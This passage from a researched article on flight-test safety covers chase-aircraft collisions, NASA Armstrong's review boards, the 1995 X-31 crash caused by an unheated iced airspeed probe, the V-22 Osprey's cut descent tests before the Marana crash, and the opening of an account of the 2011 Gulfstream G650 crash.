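| September 27, 1994 | MD520N and AH-64 helicopters, Arizona | They collided at night on the way home from a demonstration; the AH-64 pilot's night vision goggles reduced his view to the side | 1 |
| February 10, 1995 | An-70 transport, Ukraine | The An-70 suddenly changed its flight path during a control test and collided with its chase aircraft | 7 |
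| July 17, 2001 | F-16, California | It crashed while flying safety and photo chase for a decoy test; cause not given | 2 |

The three collisions happened within about five months. The An-70 was a new design with three hours of flight time, and it may have had no radio contact with its chase aircraft. In Arizona, the chase work was already over when a controller on the ground saw that the helicopters were about to collide, but the controller had no time to warn them.

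A chase aircraft can also fail on its own. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *F.T. Accidents File 1 Index* lists an XF-104 lost to flutter in the 1950s with the note "Chase!", which apparently means it was flying chase at the time. The pilot survived.

These cases don't give an accident rate, because nobody seems to have published the number of chase flights. That number must be large, since a former Edwards test pilot recalls in *Safety Chase Flights* that most flights in his time there needed three chase aircraft.

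### Keeping the second aircraft at a distance

The X-59's chase pilots usually stay 500 to 1,000 feet away and move in only when they need a closer look. Jim Less, one of those pilots, describes the rule as flying "no closer than we need to", which leaves the exact distance to the pilot's judgment. The usual distance gives pilots much more time to notice a drift than a tight formation does. If two aircraft drift together at 2 feet per second, their pilots have 10 seconds to notice when they start 20 feet apart and more than four minutes when they start 500 feet apart.

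The company chase procedure requires a chase aircraft for the first flight of a new model. A chase aircraft is also normally required for hazardous work, such as flutter tests and envelope expansion, and when the test pilot will be too busy to look out for traffic. The company also uses one on customer flights unless the chief test pilot waives it.

The chase pilot must be a test pilot who knows the aircraft, and gets a copy of the test cards. The procedure allows a telephone briefing if the project pilot and the chief test pilot agree, but the test pilot must then brief the chase pilot directly. In 1966, Fritz, rather than White, briefed the Navy pilot by telephone.

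The procedure doesn't set a minimum distance, so the team has to choose one. SETP shares a set of company rules that lists formation and chase requirements, along with the criteria for an abort, as subjects for every preflight briefing.

A chase pilot can do most of the job from several hundred feet away, including watching for traffic, relaying messages and spotting smoke. The pilot has to move closer to inspect a panel or compare instruments, but usually only for a few minutes. In the XB-70 formation, Walker flew for about 45 minutes near a wingtip he could barely see, and the test program gained nothing from it.

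Flight testers question whether a chase aircraft is always worth having. A talk at a Flight Test Safety Committee workshop was titled "Do We Really Need Chase?", and NASA expects the X-59 to fly alone more often in later phases. The case for a chase aircraft is strongest on early flights, when a team knows least about what might leak, crack or come loose. It weakens as the aircraft becomes familiar, while the risk of a collision remains. Even on a risky flight, a chase pilot may be unable to help if a failure happens too quickly or can't be seen from outside. Chase pilots were flying nearby when the X-31 crashed in 1995 and when SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014.

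## NASA's flight review boards and the 1995 X-31 crash

On January 19, 1995, an X-31 research jet crashed near Edwards after ice formed in the probe that measured its airspeed. An engineer in the control room knew that the probe had no working heater. The pilot had switched the heater on and was relying on it until seconds before he lost control, when he learned that it did not work. Managers at NASA's center at Edwards had heard a briefing on the probe 21 months earlier and let the aircraft fly with it.

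### The boards at Armstrong

The chief engineer of NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, formerly called Dryden, chairs its Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review Board. The other members are the directors of flight operations, engineering, safety, mission operations and projects, plus the chief pilot and the aviation safety officer. After consulting them and the project team, the chief engineer chooses one of four levels of review.

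| Level | Who examines the project | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chief engineer | The chief engineer |
| 2 | The chief engineer and a few experts from outside the project | The chief engineer, if the experts agree |
| 3 | The full board | The center director, on the board's recommendation |
| 4 | A flight readiness review board, then the full board | The center director, on the full board's recommendation |

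Armstrong Flight Research Center typically forms a flight readiness review board, its panel of outside experts, for a risky new program, a major modification or a flight beyond a limit the main board has approved. The panel excludes people whose familiarity with the project could sway them. It gives the team a list of actions to resolve before the main board meets, but doesn't issue a verdict. "It's not a pass-fail," the manager of the X-59 project said in AIN's *NASA Completes Initial Review Toward X-59 Supersonic Flight* (2024).

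The last step is a technical brief, held at least two working days before the flight. The team presents the results of earlier flights, the new flight plan, the accepted risks and every change to the aircraft, "no matter how small or seemingly unimportant". The directors then sign a flight request, and the chief engineer approves the flight with a signature. For minor changes during a series of flights, a "mini-tech" of less than 20 minutes can be enough.

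NASA described the same sequence for the X-59 in 2024, after the published guide had expired. The center director signs the aircraft's airworthiness certificate, and a board led by the chief engineer signs the flight request.

Exactly how Dryden's boards worked in 1995 is less clear. NASA's *Aircraft Operations Management Manual* (1992) required each center to have a review procedure "independent of line management", but only major projects had to go through all of it. Centers also had to review modifications and track each aircraft's configuration, meaning the exact parts and software it carried.

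NASA also had an associate administrator at headquarters who independently assessed aviation safety and reported separately to the head of the agency, so a warning could bypass a project and its center. Within a center, the aviation safety officer belonged to the aviation manager's staff. NASA's *SCI 236 AGARDograph Part Two* describes Armstrong's present arrangement, which treats both the chief engineer and the safety directorate as independent authorities, although the directorate also works as the project's partner.

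Dissenters at Armstrong formally record their disagreement in a minority report. Members of the main board can attach one to their recommendation, and a member of the flight readiness panel who disagrees with the majority must write one. The NASA Engineering & Safety Center (2023) also offers a forum for alternative viewpoints across the agency. These routes suit disagreements that last for days, but they don't help an engineer who has two minutes to get a fact to a pilot.

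### A probe without a heater

The two X-31s belonged to an American-German program to study how fighters could maneuver at very high angles of attack. Three paddles behind the engine deflected the exhaust to help steer the aircraft. In 1992, the team demonstrated controlled flight at a 70-degree angle of attack, far beyond the angle at which an ordinary wing stalls.

The X-31 measured its speed with a pitot tube, an open tube on the nose that faces the oncoming air. Computers calculated the speed from the difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The original tube had an electric heater to keep out ice.

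At high angles of attack, the navigation unit began to calculate large sideways motions that weren't real, according to NASA. So in 1993 the team fitted a Kiel probe, a tube with a shrouded tip that gives better readings at steep angles. NASA's *Flying Beyond the Stall* explains that the probe had no heater because the engineers didn't want to wait for a manufacturer to make a heated one.

Leaving the probe unheated was a fairly normal choice at Edwards, where the air is dry and other research aircraft had flown with unheated probes. The team's rules also kept the X-31 out of clouds and rain. But the Kiel probe's shape made it ice up more easily than an ordinary tube, and the team discovered this only after the accident. The cockpit still had a heater switch labeled "Pitot heat".

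### The last flight

Karl-Heinz Lang, a German government test pilot with well over 100 X-31 flights, took off at 1:46 p.m. It was the third flight of the day and the last the program could fund. The team considered it low risk. Lang would make small control movements in ordinary flight so that engineers could update their data on how the aircraft responded. The team had wanted to fly at 28,000 feet but accepted any altitude above 20,000 because clouds were forecast.

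Lang saw a layer of cloud at about 23,000 feet, switched on the heater and asked the test conductor to remind him to turn it off. An engineer then said on the control room's internal channel, which Lang couldn't hear, that the heater wasn't connected. The conductor finished the test point and asked about this, and the engineer repeated that it wasn't connected. The conductor still did not tell Lang.

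David Webber, another X-31 test conductor, was taking notes in the control room on the day of the crash. In a talk reproduced in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2024), he describes sitting between the engineer who knew about the problem and a conductor who "needed to be convinced". The conductor was fairly new to the program and didn't want to relay information that seemed wrong to him.

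Lang, the pilot, reported an airspeed of 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20 degrees. Rogers Smith, another of the program's pilots, later pointed out that the correct speed at that angle was about 135 to 140 knots. Lang carried on with the maneuver. He then started a device that was supposed to move the control surfaces automatically, and nothing happened. Engineers had designed it to lock out above 200 knots, so this was a second sign that the computers had the wrong speed.

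Lang was now due to return, and he and the control room began the landing checklist. When the conductor mentioned the heater, Lang said he would leave it on for a moment. The conductor replied, "We think it may not be hooked up." Lang answered sarcastically, "That's good. I like that."

A warning tone sounded a few seconds later, and the nose pitched up violently. Lang ejected about 10 seconds after the tone and seriously injured his back when he landed. The jet, which Merlin values at about $80 million, crashed within a quarter mile of an occupied house.

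### How ice made the jet uncontrollable

The ice partly blocked the probe, so the pressure inside no longer followed the aircraft's speed. As Lang descended, the pressure of the surrounding air rose, the difference between the two pressures shrank, and the indicated speed fell. Merlin and colleagues write that this falsely assured Lang that the heater was working. The reading went from much too high to much too low, so it must have looked right at some point during the descent.

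The flight control computers used airspeed to set the gains, which determine how far the control surfaces move in response to the pilot or a disturbance. A slow aircraft needs large movements because the air pushes weakly on the surfaces. By the end, the computers were calculating a speed between 48 and 100 knots, while the jet was flying at about 170 knots.

The force on a control surface grows roughly with the square of the speed, so each degree of movement had about three times the effect it would have had at 100 knots and more than 12 times the effect at 48 knots. The jet overshot with every correction, and the swings grew until it was out of control. After Lang ejected, the ice melted, the gains returned toward their proper values, and the empty jet steadied before it hit the ground.

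### Who could have stopped the flight

According to Webber, the team had two minutes to solve the problem, which is short but much longer than the few seconds a control room might have during flutter. There were at least five chances to change the outcome.

| Moment | Who had the information | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds are forecast near the test altitude | Lang and the control room | Postpone the flight or keep well away from moist air |
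| Lang switches on the heater | The engineer, then the conductor | Tell Lang that it isn't connected |
| Lang reads 207 knots at 20 degrees | Lang and the control room | Stop the test and check the speed against another instrument |
| The automatic device doesn't respond | Lang and the control room | Ask why it has locked out |
| The indicated speed falls far too low | Lang and the control room | Select the backup control mode |

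Lang also had a small standby airspeed indicator near his right knee. It used a separate tube and probably showed close to the true speed, but he never checked it.

Dana Purifoy, the chase pilot, could also have supplied a speed if he had known that anyone needed it. The control room normally relayed Lang's remarks to the chase aircraft, but the team had turned the relay off because it caused too much static. Purifoy therefore didn't hear the remark about 207 knots. He saw vapor trailing from the X-31's wingtips, a sign of moist air, but his first indication of trouble was the jet pitching up.

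Static in the control room also kept John Bosworth, Dryden's chief engineer for the X-31, from making out what Lang said about the heater. According to Levine in *X-31's loss*, Bosworth later told a panel that he should have asked everyone to stand by and say clearly what was going on. Patrick Stoliker, the lead controls engineer, told the same panel that people in the room had noticed the airspeed discrepancy but hadn't told everyone or understood what it meant.

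Accounts differ on whether Lang knew that the heater was inoperative. The crew chief told investigators that he had warned Lang before the flight, and Lang denied it. NASA's history says Lang had also received a briefing on the change early on. But four of the five active X-31 pilots believed that the heater worked, so Lang's mistake can't have been just a personal lapse.

### How the change passed review

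The team presented the new probe to Dryden's management at a mini-tech brief on April 6, 1993. The notes don't mention the heater. The engineer who gave the briefing later said those present had discussed it, but nobody recorded what they concluded. They probably thought ice was unlikely in the desert.

The people who handled the change afterward had several chances to spread the word:

- The engineers who requested the change did not mention heating.
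- The author of the engineering order assumed that the new probe was heated.
- The author of the work order correctly had the heater's circuit breaker disabled, but did not ask for an "inoperative" label on the switch.
- An engineer drafted a notice that would have told everyone, but it disappeared before publication. Investigators found it on the engineer's computer.
- Nobody updated the flight manual or the checklist for returning to base. A change that would have added a question about pitot heat to the preflight checklist had not yet taken effect.

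Nobody had to confirm receiving such notices, so the missing one caused no alarm. The ground crew also sometimes swapped the heated and unheated probes between flights, so a pilot had to know which one was on the nose that day.

People became less likely to ask questions the longer the X-31 flew without trouble. Merlin and colleagues count about 150 flights with the new probe, while Webber counts about 300, perhaps because he includes both aircraft. By 1995, some of the manufacturer's most experienced people had moved to its next project, and their replacements had to learn the aircraft from outdated documents.

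### What the hazard analyses missed

Analysts had considered a loss of airspeed data long before the crash. In 1989, the contractor's analysts listed a plugged tube as a possible cause. They expected the flight control system to detect the failure and switch to a backup mode, leaving the aircraft somewhat harder to fly. NASA's analysts came to much the same conclusion in 1992 and classed the hazard as an accepted risk.

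They were wrong about what the system could detect. Two air data computers each calculated the speed, and the system raised an alarm if they disagreed. This could reveal a faulty computer but not a blocked tube, because both computers took their pressure from the same probe. When ice blocked it, both calculated the same wrong speed.

Before the X-31 first flew, engineers fed false pressures into a simulator that used the aircraft's real hardware, and the simulated jet went out of control. They didn't file a problem report, because they believed that only a sudden event, such as a bird hitting the probe during takeoff or landing, could cause this. They calculated that the pilot would then have time to select the backup mode, but they didn't check that with Dryden's flight operations staff. Icing seemed implausible because the probe had a heater at the time and the X-31 would fly only in clear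 weather. Nobody reopened the analysis when the probe no longer had a heater.

A review board would have found this flaw hard to catch from the paperwork, because the analysts had named the hazard, the cause and a precaution. To see that the precaution wouldn't work, a reviewer would have had to know that one tube fed both computers and ask what would happen if it gave a false reading instead of none.

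### Would the backup mode have saved the jet?

The X-31 had a backup mode for this kind of failure, called R3, which used fixed gains and didn't need an airspeed reading. It worked from 450 knots down to landing, and pilots had landed safely in it after several computer failures early in the program. Merlin and colleagues conclude that Lang could have saved the aircraft by pressing the button for R3 at any time before he lost control.

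This is probably right, but R3 had two sets of gains, and the system chose which to start with based on the last airspeed it had accepted as valid. With a false reading, it might have started with the wrong set, and Lang would then have had to switch to the other.

The bigger obstacle was that nothing prompted Lang to use the R3 backup mode. Its button lit up only if the system detected a failure, and the team had no procedure for selecting the mode without that alert. Pilots didn't practice using it outside planned tests, and they normally discussed it with the control room first. Pilots of the X-29, an earlier Dryden research jet, had routinely flown in its backup modes. To use R3, Lang would have had to diagnose a failure that the analysts had misunderstood, and then do something he hadn't trained for.

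### The investigators' findings and "Breaking the Chain"

The mishap board attributed the crash to ice, the false pressure readings and the wrong gains that followed. It also listed the flawed safety analyses and the failure to act on the simulator results as causes. The contributing causes included the unheated probe and the failure to tell people about it. The board recommended new safety analyses that looked for single points of failure, an audit of every cockpit switch and label, better control of temporary notices, and system safety training for everyone on the program.

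The board did not fault Lang for not realizing the heater was off, or count the control room's actions as a cause. Several members of the test team thought this too lenient. They believed that a 70-knot error and suspected icing should have stopped the test, regardless of the state of the paperwork. The board had noted that nobody called for a pause, so the disagreement was partly about how much that mattered. The critics seem right that the team could have known something was badly wrong without understanding the fault.

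About 10 years later, Dryden made their point the main lesson of "Breaking the Chain", a 39-minute video about the accident that flight testers still use in training. In the video, Ken Szalai, the center's director at the time of the crash, says the right response to something you don't understand is "let's call a halt here". He also told the later panel that control room teams must practice handling failures, because unprepared people are unlikely to sort one out in a few seconds.

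Webber thinks it isn't enough to rely on breaking the chain of events on the day, because that depends on having somebody in the room who can connect the clues, and such people tend to leave as a program matures. He suggests a planned pause to correct the manuals, checklists and temporary notices before those people leave. During such a pause, someone might well have labeled the heater switch, but they would not necessarily have found the error in the hazard analysis.

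### Authority or information?

The failure was mainly one of information. Lang could have ended the test at any time, and the conductor could have told him to. Stopping would have meant losing a few data points on a routine flight. A veto would not have helped the managers in 1993 either, because they had no reason to use it based on the safety analyses.

Different people had different parts of the information. One engineer knew that the heater was disconnected. Lang and several people in the control room knew that the airspeed looked wrong. The engineers who had run the early simulations knew that a false airspeed could destroy the aircraft. Lang had seen the same loss of control in the simulator, but he didn't connect it with the airspeed reading.

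Authority mattered in one respect, because the engineer who knew about the heater had to go through a conductor who doubted him. The team's stated policy let anyone speak up at any time, but Merlin and colleagues see signs of hesitation in the transcript, perhaps out of deference to senior people. If the engineer had been free to call Lang directly, Lang would have had more time to think and no reason to trust the falling airspeed.

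A written limit could have worked even without that call. The speed that matched each angle of attack was common knowledge on the program, but it wasn't in the flight manual. If the test card had required Lang to stop when his airspeed reading differed from that speed by more than 20 knots, the test would have ended at 207 knots, while the conductor was still unsure about the heater.

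## The V-22 Osprey and the descent tests that were cut

A V-22 Osprey crashed at Marana, Arizona, on April 8, 2000, killing 19 Marines. Several people had each known part of what was wrong before the X-31 crashed, but nobody knew how violently the V-22 could roll in a steep, slow descent. The V-22 program flew fewer than a third of the planned flight tests that might have shown this.

The V-22 is a tiltrotor, with a large rotor on an engine pod, or nacelle, at each wingtip. It takes off and lands like a helicopter with the nacelles upright, and tilts them forward to fly like an airplane.

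### How a rotor loses lift in its own wake

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. In forward flight or a gentle descent, the rotor leaves that air behind, but in a steep descent at low forward speed it can sink into the air it has pushed down. *Model for Vortex Ring State Influence on Rotorcraft Flight Dynamics* (Johnson, 2004) describes how the swirls of air from the blade tips then collect in a ring. In this condition, called vortex ring state, the air flows down through the rotor, outward, up around the edge and down through the rotor again.

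A rotor that starts to sink faster usually gains thrust, which slows the descent. In vortex ring state it loses thrust, so it sinks even faster. Adding power makes the loss worse, and the pilot has to escape by gaining forward speed.

The danger depends on how the descent rate compares with the speed at which the rotor pushes air down in a hover. Johnson calculates that speed as

v = √(T / 2ρA)

where T is the rotor's thrust, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area the blades sweep. In a vertical descent, the unstable range runs from about half of v to one and a half times v. For a 45,000-pound V-22 with 38-foot rotors near sea level, v is about 3,900 feet per minute, so the unstable range would start at about 1,900. A helicopter with less weight on each square foot of rotor gets into trouble sooner. In flight tests that engineers reported in 1949, a small Sikorsky R-4 was already shaking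 badly at about 500 feet per minute.

Johnson found that flight tests of a helicopter and a tiltrotor gave nearly the same boundary for vortex ring state. A helicopter that crosses it drops, but a tiltrotor can roll, because its rotors sit side by side and if one crosses first, that side loses lift. Turning can cause this, because at low speed the V-22 turns by tilting one rotor back and the other forward, which can push the inside rotor over the boundary. The normal roll controls may then be too weak to stop the roll, and the pilot has to tilt the nacelles forward and fly out, which there may not be time to do near the ground.

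### Four losses from 1991 to 2000

The Marana crash was the third of four V-22 losses in this period and the only one investigators attributed to vortex ring state. The causes below come from the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which Secretary of Defense William Cohen appointed in December 2000.

| Date | Stage | Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Developmental testing, on the aircraft's first flight | Someone had miswired two of the three sensors that measure roll | 0 |
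| July 1992 | Developmental testing, approaching Quantico, Virginia | An engine swallowed leaked oil and caught fire, and the fire destroyed the shaft that should have driven its rotor from the other engine | 7 |
| April 2000 | Operational evaluation, Marana | Vortex ring state in a steep night approach | 19 |
| December 2000 | Service, on a training flight by the first operational squadron in North Carolina | A hydraulic line failed, and a software fault made the aircraft uncontrollable when the pilot reset the flight controls | 4 |

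In developmental testing, test pilots and engineers find out how an aircraft behaves and set its limits. In an operational evaluation, experienced military crews then fly realistic missions within those limits. The panel wrote that an operational evaluation "should not be discovering major safety issues", but a major safety issue was discovered during the evaluation flight at Marana, with 15 passengers on board.

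### The approach to Marana

Two V-22s were coming in to land in formation at night. According to Pop A Smoke, a site for Marine helicopter and tiltrotor veterans, the lead aircraft was almost 2,000 feet too high at the point where the pilots were due to start tilting their nacelles up. Its pilot descended steeply while slowing down. The second pilot began tilting his nacelles 11 seconds after the leader, briefly climbed, and then descended at more than 3,900 feet per minute, presumably to get back into position.

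At about 300 feet, the second aircraft was flying at 40 knots and still sinking at more than 2,000 feet per minute. It rolled and hit the ground nose down and inverted.

The flight manual warned pilots not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute below 40 knots. The Navy's legal investigators concluded that the crew's steep, slow approach was the main cause of the crash and that the lead crew's poor coordination contributed. They were also troubled by "how 'easy' it was for the recipe of uncontrolled flight to be concocted".

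### From 103 test conditions to 33

That remark appears in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to the Secretary of Defense that also gives the best account of the missing tests. The V-22's developmental flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule, partly because the aircraft needed modifications and a lot of unplanned maintenance. The program then rearranged the tests "numerous times" to save time and money.

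One group of tests was meant to examine the V-22's handling at various descent rates, speeds and weights, including conditions that can lead to vortex ring state. The original plan had 103 test conditions, but the program cut it to 49 and flew 33. The remaining 16 were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavily loaded aircraft. GAO attributes the cut to "cost and schedule recovery", a pressure that Gulfstream's test team also felt before its 2011 crash.

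GAO saw a wider problem in how the Pentagon tested weapons. A program that failed a test could lose funding, so its managers had a reason to put off difficult tests. The panel similarly complained that testing had become "largely a report card" and that engineers did too little testing just to explore a design. It also faulted the Pentagon for giving the V-22 no reserve funds for unexpected problems.

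In the descents they did fly, the test pilots were checking that the warning at 800 feet per minute was safe. The panel counted 10 data points below 40 knots, all flown above 10,000 feet. Seven exceeded 800 feet per minute, and the fastest descent was 1,700 feet per minute at 8 knots. The V-22 behaved acceptably, and the pilots did not go on to look for the conditions in which it would not.

### Did anyone have to approve the cut?

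GAO does not name any official who agreed to remove the test conditions or any safety board that reviewed the decision. The panel describes a safety process in which engineers identify hazards, rate them and track the precautions, but it describes no step that requires anyone to approve the removal of a test.

According to the panel, the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which oversaw the V-22's development, cut the descent tests short. It asked for no further exploration after the operational test team assured it that the 800-foot limit would be acceptable for the evaluation. The team could reasonably judge whether its crews could fly their missions within the limit, but it had no way of knowing what would happen to a crew that exceeded it.

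The aircraft then went through two reviews before the evaluation. NAVAIR held a flight readiness review to decide whether the tested envelope was large enough and whether the V-22 was safe to hand over. The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey found 40 serious deficiencies still open and recommended going ahead if the Navy approved a plan to resolve them. GAO lists the seven that the board considered most important for the evaluation. They include poor reliability, cargo handling and lightning protection, but not vortex ring state. Test pilots had not yet flown the V-22 into vortex ring state, so nobody had noticed a deficiency there for the inspectors to list.

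The program's safety engineers knew about the basic hazard. In 1995, they recorded that the V-22 could lose rotor thrust in several ways, including by settling into its own wake, but they did not mention that this could cause a roll. They rated the loss of thrust potentially catastrophic but remote, and listed one precaution, "Training".

Training was a weak precaution because it depends on what testing has found. According to the Navy's evaluation report, the manual's warnings were inadequate because descent testing was incomplete. The flight simulator could reproduce the rapid descent but not the loss of control that followed.

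Poor communication made this worse. The manual's only warning about vortex ring state was in the emergency section, under "Settling with Power". In the Navy, that phrase means something else, and vortex ring state is called "power settling". The Army uses the two terms the other way round, and the engineer who wrote the warning had trained in the Army.

### Why a canceled test can escape review

If a program cancels a test, the safety board has no worksheet to review, and no crew is at risk. At Edwards, a commander has to approve a change that raises a test's risk, but removing the most dangerous test point appears to lower that risk.

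Suppose a descent test has a 1 in 200 chance of killing its two pilots. The Edwards matrix would rate that risk HIGH, and a board might welcome the test's cancellation. But suppose that without the test's data, each of 5,000 later flights has an added 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that kills all 20 people aboard, a risk the board would not have rated. Canceling the test would then cause 10 deaths on average, compared with 0.01 from flying it.

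Cutting tests also changes who is exposed to the risk. A test crew can approach the boundary in small steps at 10,000 feet, with sensors on the aircraft and engineers watching. The operational crew at Marana reached it at 300 feet, at night, carrying passengers who had no say in the decision to cut the tests.

Canceling a test does not necessarily pass a risk on to users. The test may duplicate another, or the program may be able to keep users well away from untested conditions. The V-22's descent limit of 800 feet per minute was supposed to keep pilots away from those conditions, so its effectiveness depended largely on how easily a pilot could exceed it by accident.

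The descent-rate limit was very easy to exceed. Evaluation pilots later showed in a simulator that pulling the thrust lever all the way back at about 40 knots produced a descent of more than 3,000 feet per minute within 3 seconds. The airspeed indicator was also unreliable below 40 knots, where the limit applied. A reviewer who knew both facts would have had a good reason to ask what would happen if the aircraft exceeded the limit.

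The canceled tests may not have answered that question. GAO believed they would have provided "considerable knowledge", but it doesn't list the planned descent rates. If the tests had stopped at 1,700 feet per minute, as the flown tests did, they might have found nothing. By Johnson's formula, a heavier aircraft also has to descend faster to reach vortex ring state, so the 16 heavyweight conditions were not necessarily the most informative. The program needed pilots to keep increasing the descent rate until they found the boundary, and the panel's account suggests that nobody had planned to do this before the crash.

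### The program's account and the critics'

The Marine Corps and the V-22's defenders emphasize that the crew exceeded a published limit. FlightGlobal reported that the program said the aircraft "was flown outside the safe limit" for its descent rate. Pop A Smoke says that vortex ring state can affect all rotorcraft and that people have "unduly linked" it with the V-22.

Ordinary helicopter practice partly supports the decision to cut the tests. The manuals for the Marines' CH-46 and CH-53 helicopters gave no specific limit for descents at low forward speed. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who was independent of the program, acknowledged that the military had historically not explored such descents in other rotorcraft. The V-22 program had at least set a limit and tested somewhat beyond it.

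Critics focus on the decision to cut the descent tests. *Fighting with Failures Series*, by the watchdog group POGO, lists them among the program's "short cuts". The test office warned in November 2000 that a pilot who exceeded the descent limit might get no recognizable warning before the aircraft rolled uncontrollably.

The comparison with helicopters is weakest when it comes to the consequences of settling. The panel found records of six Navy and Marine helicopter accidents from settling since 1988. Five were hard landings with some damage, and one destroyed the aircraft. Pilots and engineers used to helicopters could reasonably believe that settling should be avoided but was probably survivable. The V-22's side-by-side rotors made that experience a poor guide, which was a good reason to test it more thoroughly than a helicopter.

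The two sides also disagreed about what the test office had concluded. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) on November 30, the Pentagon's spokesman said the office had found the V-22 ready for production. Defense and the National Interest, a site critical of the program, pointed out that recommending for or against full production wasn't the office's job. In its report, the office had called the aircraft operationally effective but not operationally suitable, mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain, and had asked for more descent testing. The North Carolina crash happened 11 days after the briefing.

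### The descent tests after 2000

After the Marana crash, NAVAIR ordered a proper search for the boundary of vortex ring state. By the time the December crash grounded the fleet, pilots had flown 57 test events and entered full vortex ring state seven times, each time below 40 knots and sinking at 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute. They felt less shaking beforehand than they would have in most helicopters.

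The Pentagon's panel recommended finishing these tests and holding a readiness review before each phase of the return to operations. A NASA panel also called for a return to flight testing "without delay", according to AIN's *Rotorcraft Update* (2008). The NASA panel wanted more aircraft, people and money for the tests, and a new cockpit display of the descent rate.

The V-22 flew again on May 29, 2002. *V-22 Starts High Rate of Descent Testing*, a Navy account by Carroll, describes the start of the main series of descent tests that November. The team set aside one specially instrumented aircraft and flew 13 test points on the first day. Phase I checked the existing descent rate limit of 800 feet per minute below 40 knots, and Phase II would explore vortex ring state.

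The pilots descended a little faster and flew forward a little more slowly each time. Lewis, reporting for FlightGlobal, describes an entry into vortex ring state at a descent rate of 2,000 feet per minute and a forward speed of 16 knots. That descent rate was two and a half times the permitted rate and close to the start of the unstable range under Johnson's formula. The pilot recovered by briefly tilting the nacelles forward.

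The old limit had therefore been sound, as the Marine Corps maintained. But the program now knew how much margin the limit gave, what happened when an aircraft exceeded it and how to recover, none of which the Marana crew could have learned from the manual.

Soon after the crash, NAVAIR had also added an explanation of vortex ring state to the manual, moved the 800-foot figure into the operating limits and told pilots to avoid turning or rolling inputs in a fast descent. For a time it tied the limit to nacelle angle instead of airspeed, which some pilots considered too restrictive.

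The Pentagon's panel also wanted a cockpit warning if the tests confirmed that pilots got little natural warning. In the next operational evaluation, crews completed every mission without entering the danger area. In its summary, the test office, DOT&E (2005), credits this to a "well defined and avoidable" boundary and better pilot training, and mentions no warning device. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on September 28, 2005.

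The return to flight also made it harder to drop a test unnoticed. The team could begin each block of tests only after completing the necessary earlier ones (DOT&E, 2003), and operational squadrons had to wait until the descent tests had confirmed a safe envelope. Under such a rule, a manager who wants to cancel a test has to explain why the next stage can go ahead without it. The test office also took part in the program's reviews and approved a revised master test plan (DOT&E, 2004). Someone who approves the whole plan can notice a gap that a board reviewing one test at a time would miss.

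Some parts of the flight envelope remained closed. In 2005, pilots complained that limits on banking and pitching made it harder to evade ground fire, and the test office recommended more developmental tests so that the limits could be relaxed. It also warned that crews would probably not survive losing both engines below 1,600 feet in helicopter mode. These were risks for later users, but the office had stated them openly, so commanders could plan around them.

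### What recent safety reviews found

V-22 crews still fly with unresolved risks. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that 28 of the program's aircraft-specific risk assessments remained unresolved in June 2025, with a median age of about nine years. Before a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023, the program office had not told V-22 units the results of its earlier rotor gearbox assessments.

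NAVAIR's own review, published in December 2025, found that the program had been too slow to plan, fund and carry out its fixes. The Air Current reports that 12 unresolved risks were rated I-D, potentially catastrophic but remote, the same rating engineers gave settling in 1995. Six of the 12 had already occurred, in 74 separate in-flight events, and three of those events were catastrophic. The "remote" rating may have made these hazards seem less urgent than they were.

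The program has also made many safety fixes. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) counts 69 safety deficiencies corrected through flight testing and 176 safety-related hardware changes since 2006. The Pentagon accepted all five of GAO's recommendations. The fixes will matter for years, since the Marine Corps received the last of its 359 V-22s only in July 2026 (Sampson, *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*, 2026).

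GAO found that V-22 units had raised inexperienced crews and overworked maintainers among their main safety concerns, but the program office's risk process excluded these concerns because the individual services manage personnel and training. This bears directly on Marana because in 1995 the program had relied on training as its only precaution against settling. If training is outside the process that tracks the hazard, the engineers who depend on that training may not find out when it is inadequate.

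## The 2011 Gulfstream G650 crash

The V-22 program cut the flight tests that might have revealed how its aircraft could roll. Gulfstream, an American maker of business jets, did fly the relevant tests on its new G650, and twice the jet rolled right just after takeoff without a command from the pilot. Each time, the test team settled on an explanation that turned out to be wrong. On April 2, 2011, at Roswell, New Mexico, the jet rolled a third time, and its right wingtip hit the runway. The two pilots and two engineers on board died.

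The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the accident. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (NTSB, 2012) attributes the crash to takeoff speeds that were too low, the team's increasingly aggressive attempts to achieve them, and Gulfstream's inadequate investigation of the earlier rolls.

### A takeoff speed that was too low

A jet must be able to continue its takeoff if an engine fails when the jet is going too fast to stop on the runway. To test this, the copilot pulls one engine back to idle during the takeoff run, and the pilot continues the takeoff on the other.

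The takeoff safety speed, V2, is the speed the jet should reach by the time it is 35 feet up with one engine out. The G650 needs less runway when V2 is lower. Gulfstream had guaranteed that the jet could take off from about 6,000 feet of runway at sea level, and had to keep V2 close to its target to meet that guarantee.

A slower wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle to produce the same lift, which brings it closer to a stall. FAA rules therefore set a minimum V2 of 1.13 times the stall speed, and Gulfstream chose that minimum.

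The mistake came from work on an older jet, the GIV. Its engineers first worked forward from the lowest speeds at which it could leave the ground, and got a V2 slightly below the legal minimum. They then started from the minimum and worked backward to the other takeoff speeds. Gulfstream worked backward again for the G650, although the FAA had since redefined the stall speed and set the minimum V2 at a smaller multiple of it than the earlier 1.2. Working forward from the G650's test data would have shown that the jet would be flying well above the new minimum speed by the time it reached a height of 35 feet.

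| Speed | Used on April 2 | Corrected after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot starts raising the nose | 127 knots | 137 knots |
| Jet leaves the ground | 132 knots | 140 knots |
| V2, at 35 feet | 135 knots | 150 knots |

The original takeoff speeds allowed the jet to gain only 3 knots between leaving the ground and reaching 35 feet, compared with 10 knots under the corrected speeds. To stay within 3 knots, the pilot had to pull the nose up early and steeply, just above the runway.

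### Why the wing stalled without warning

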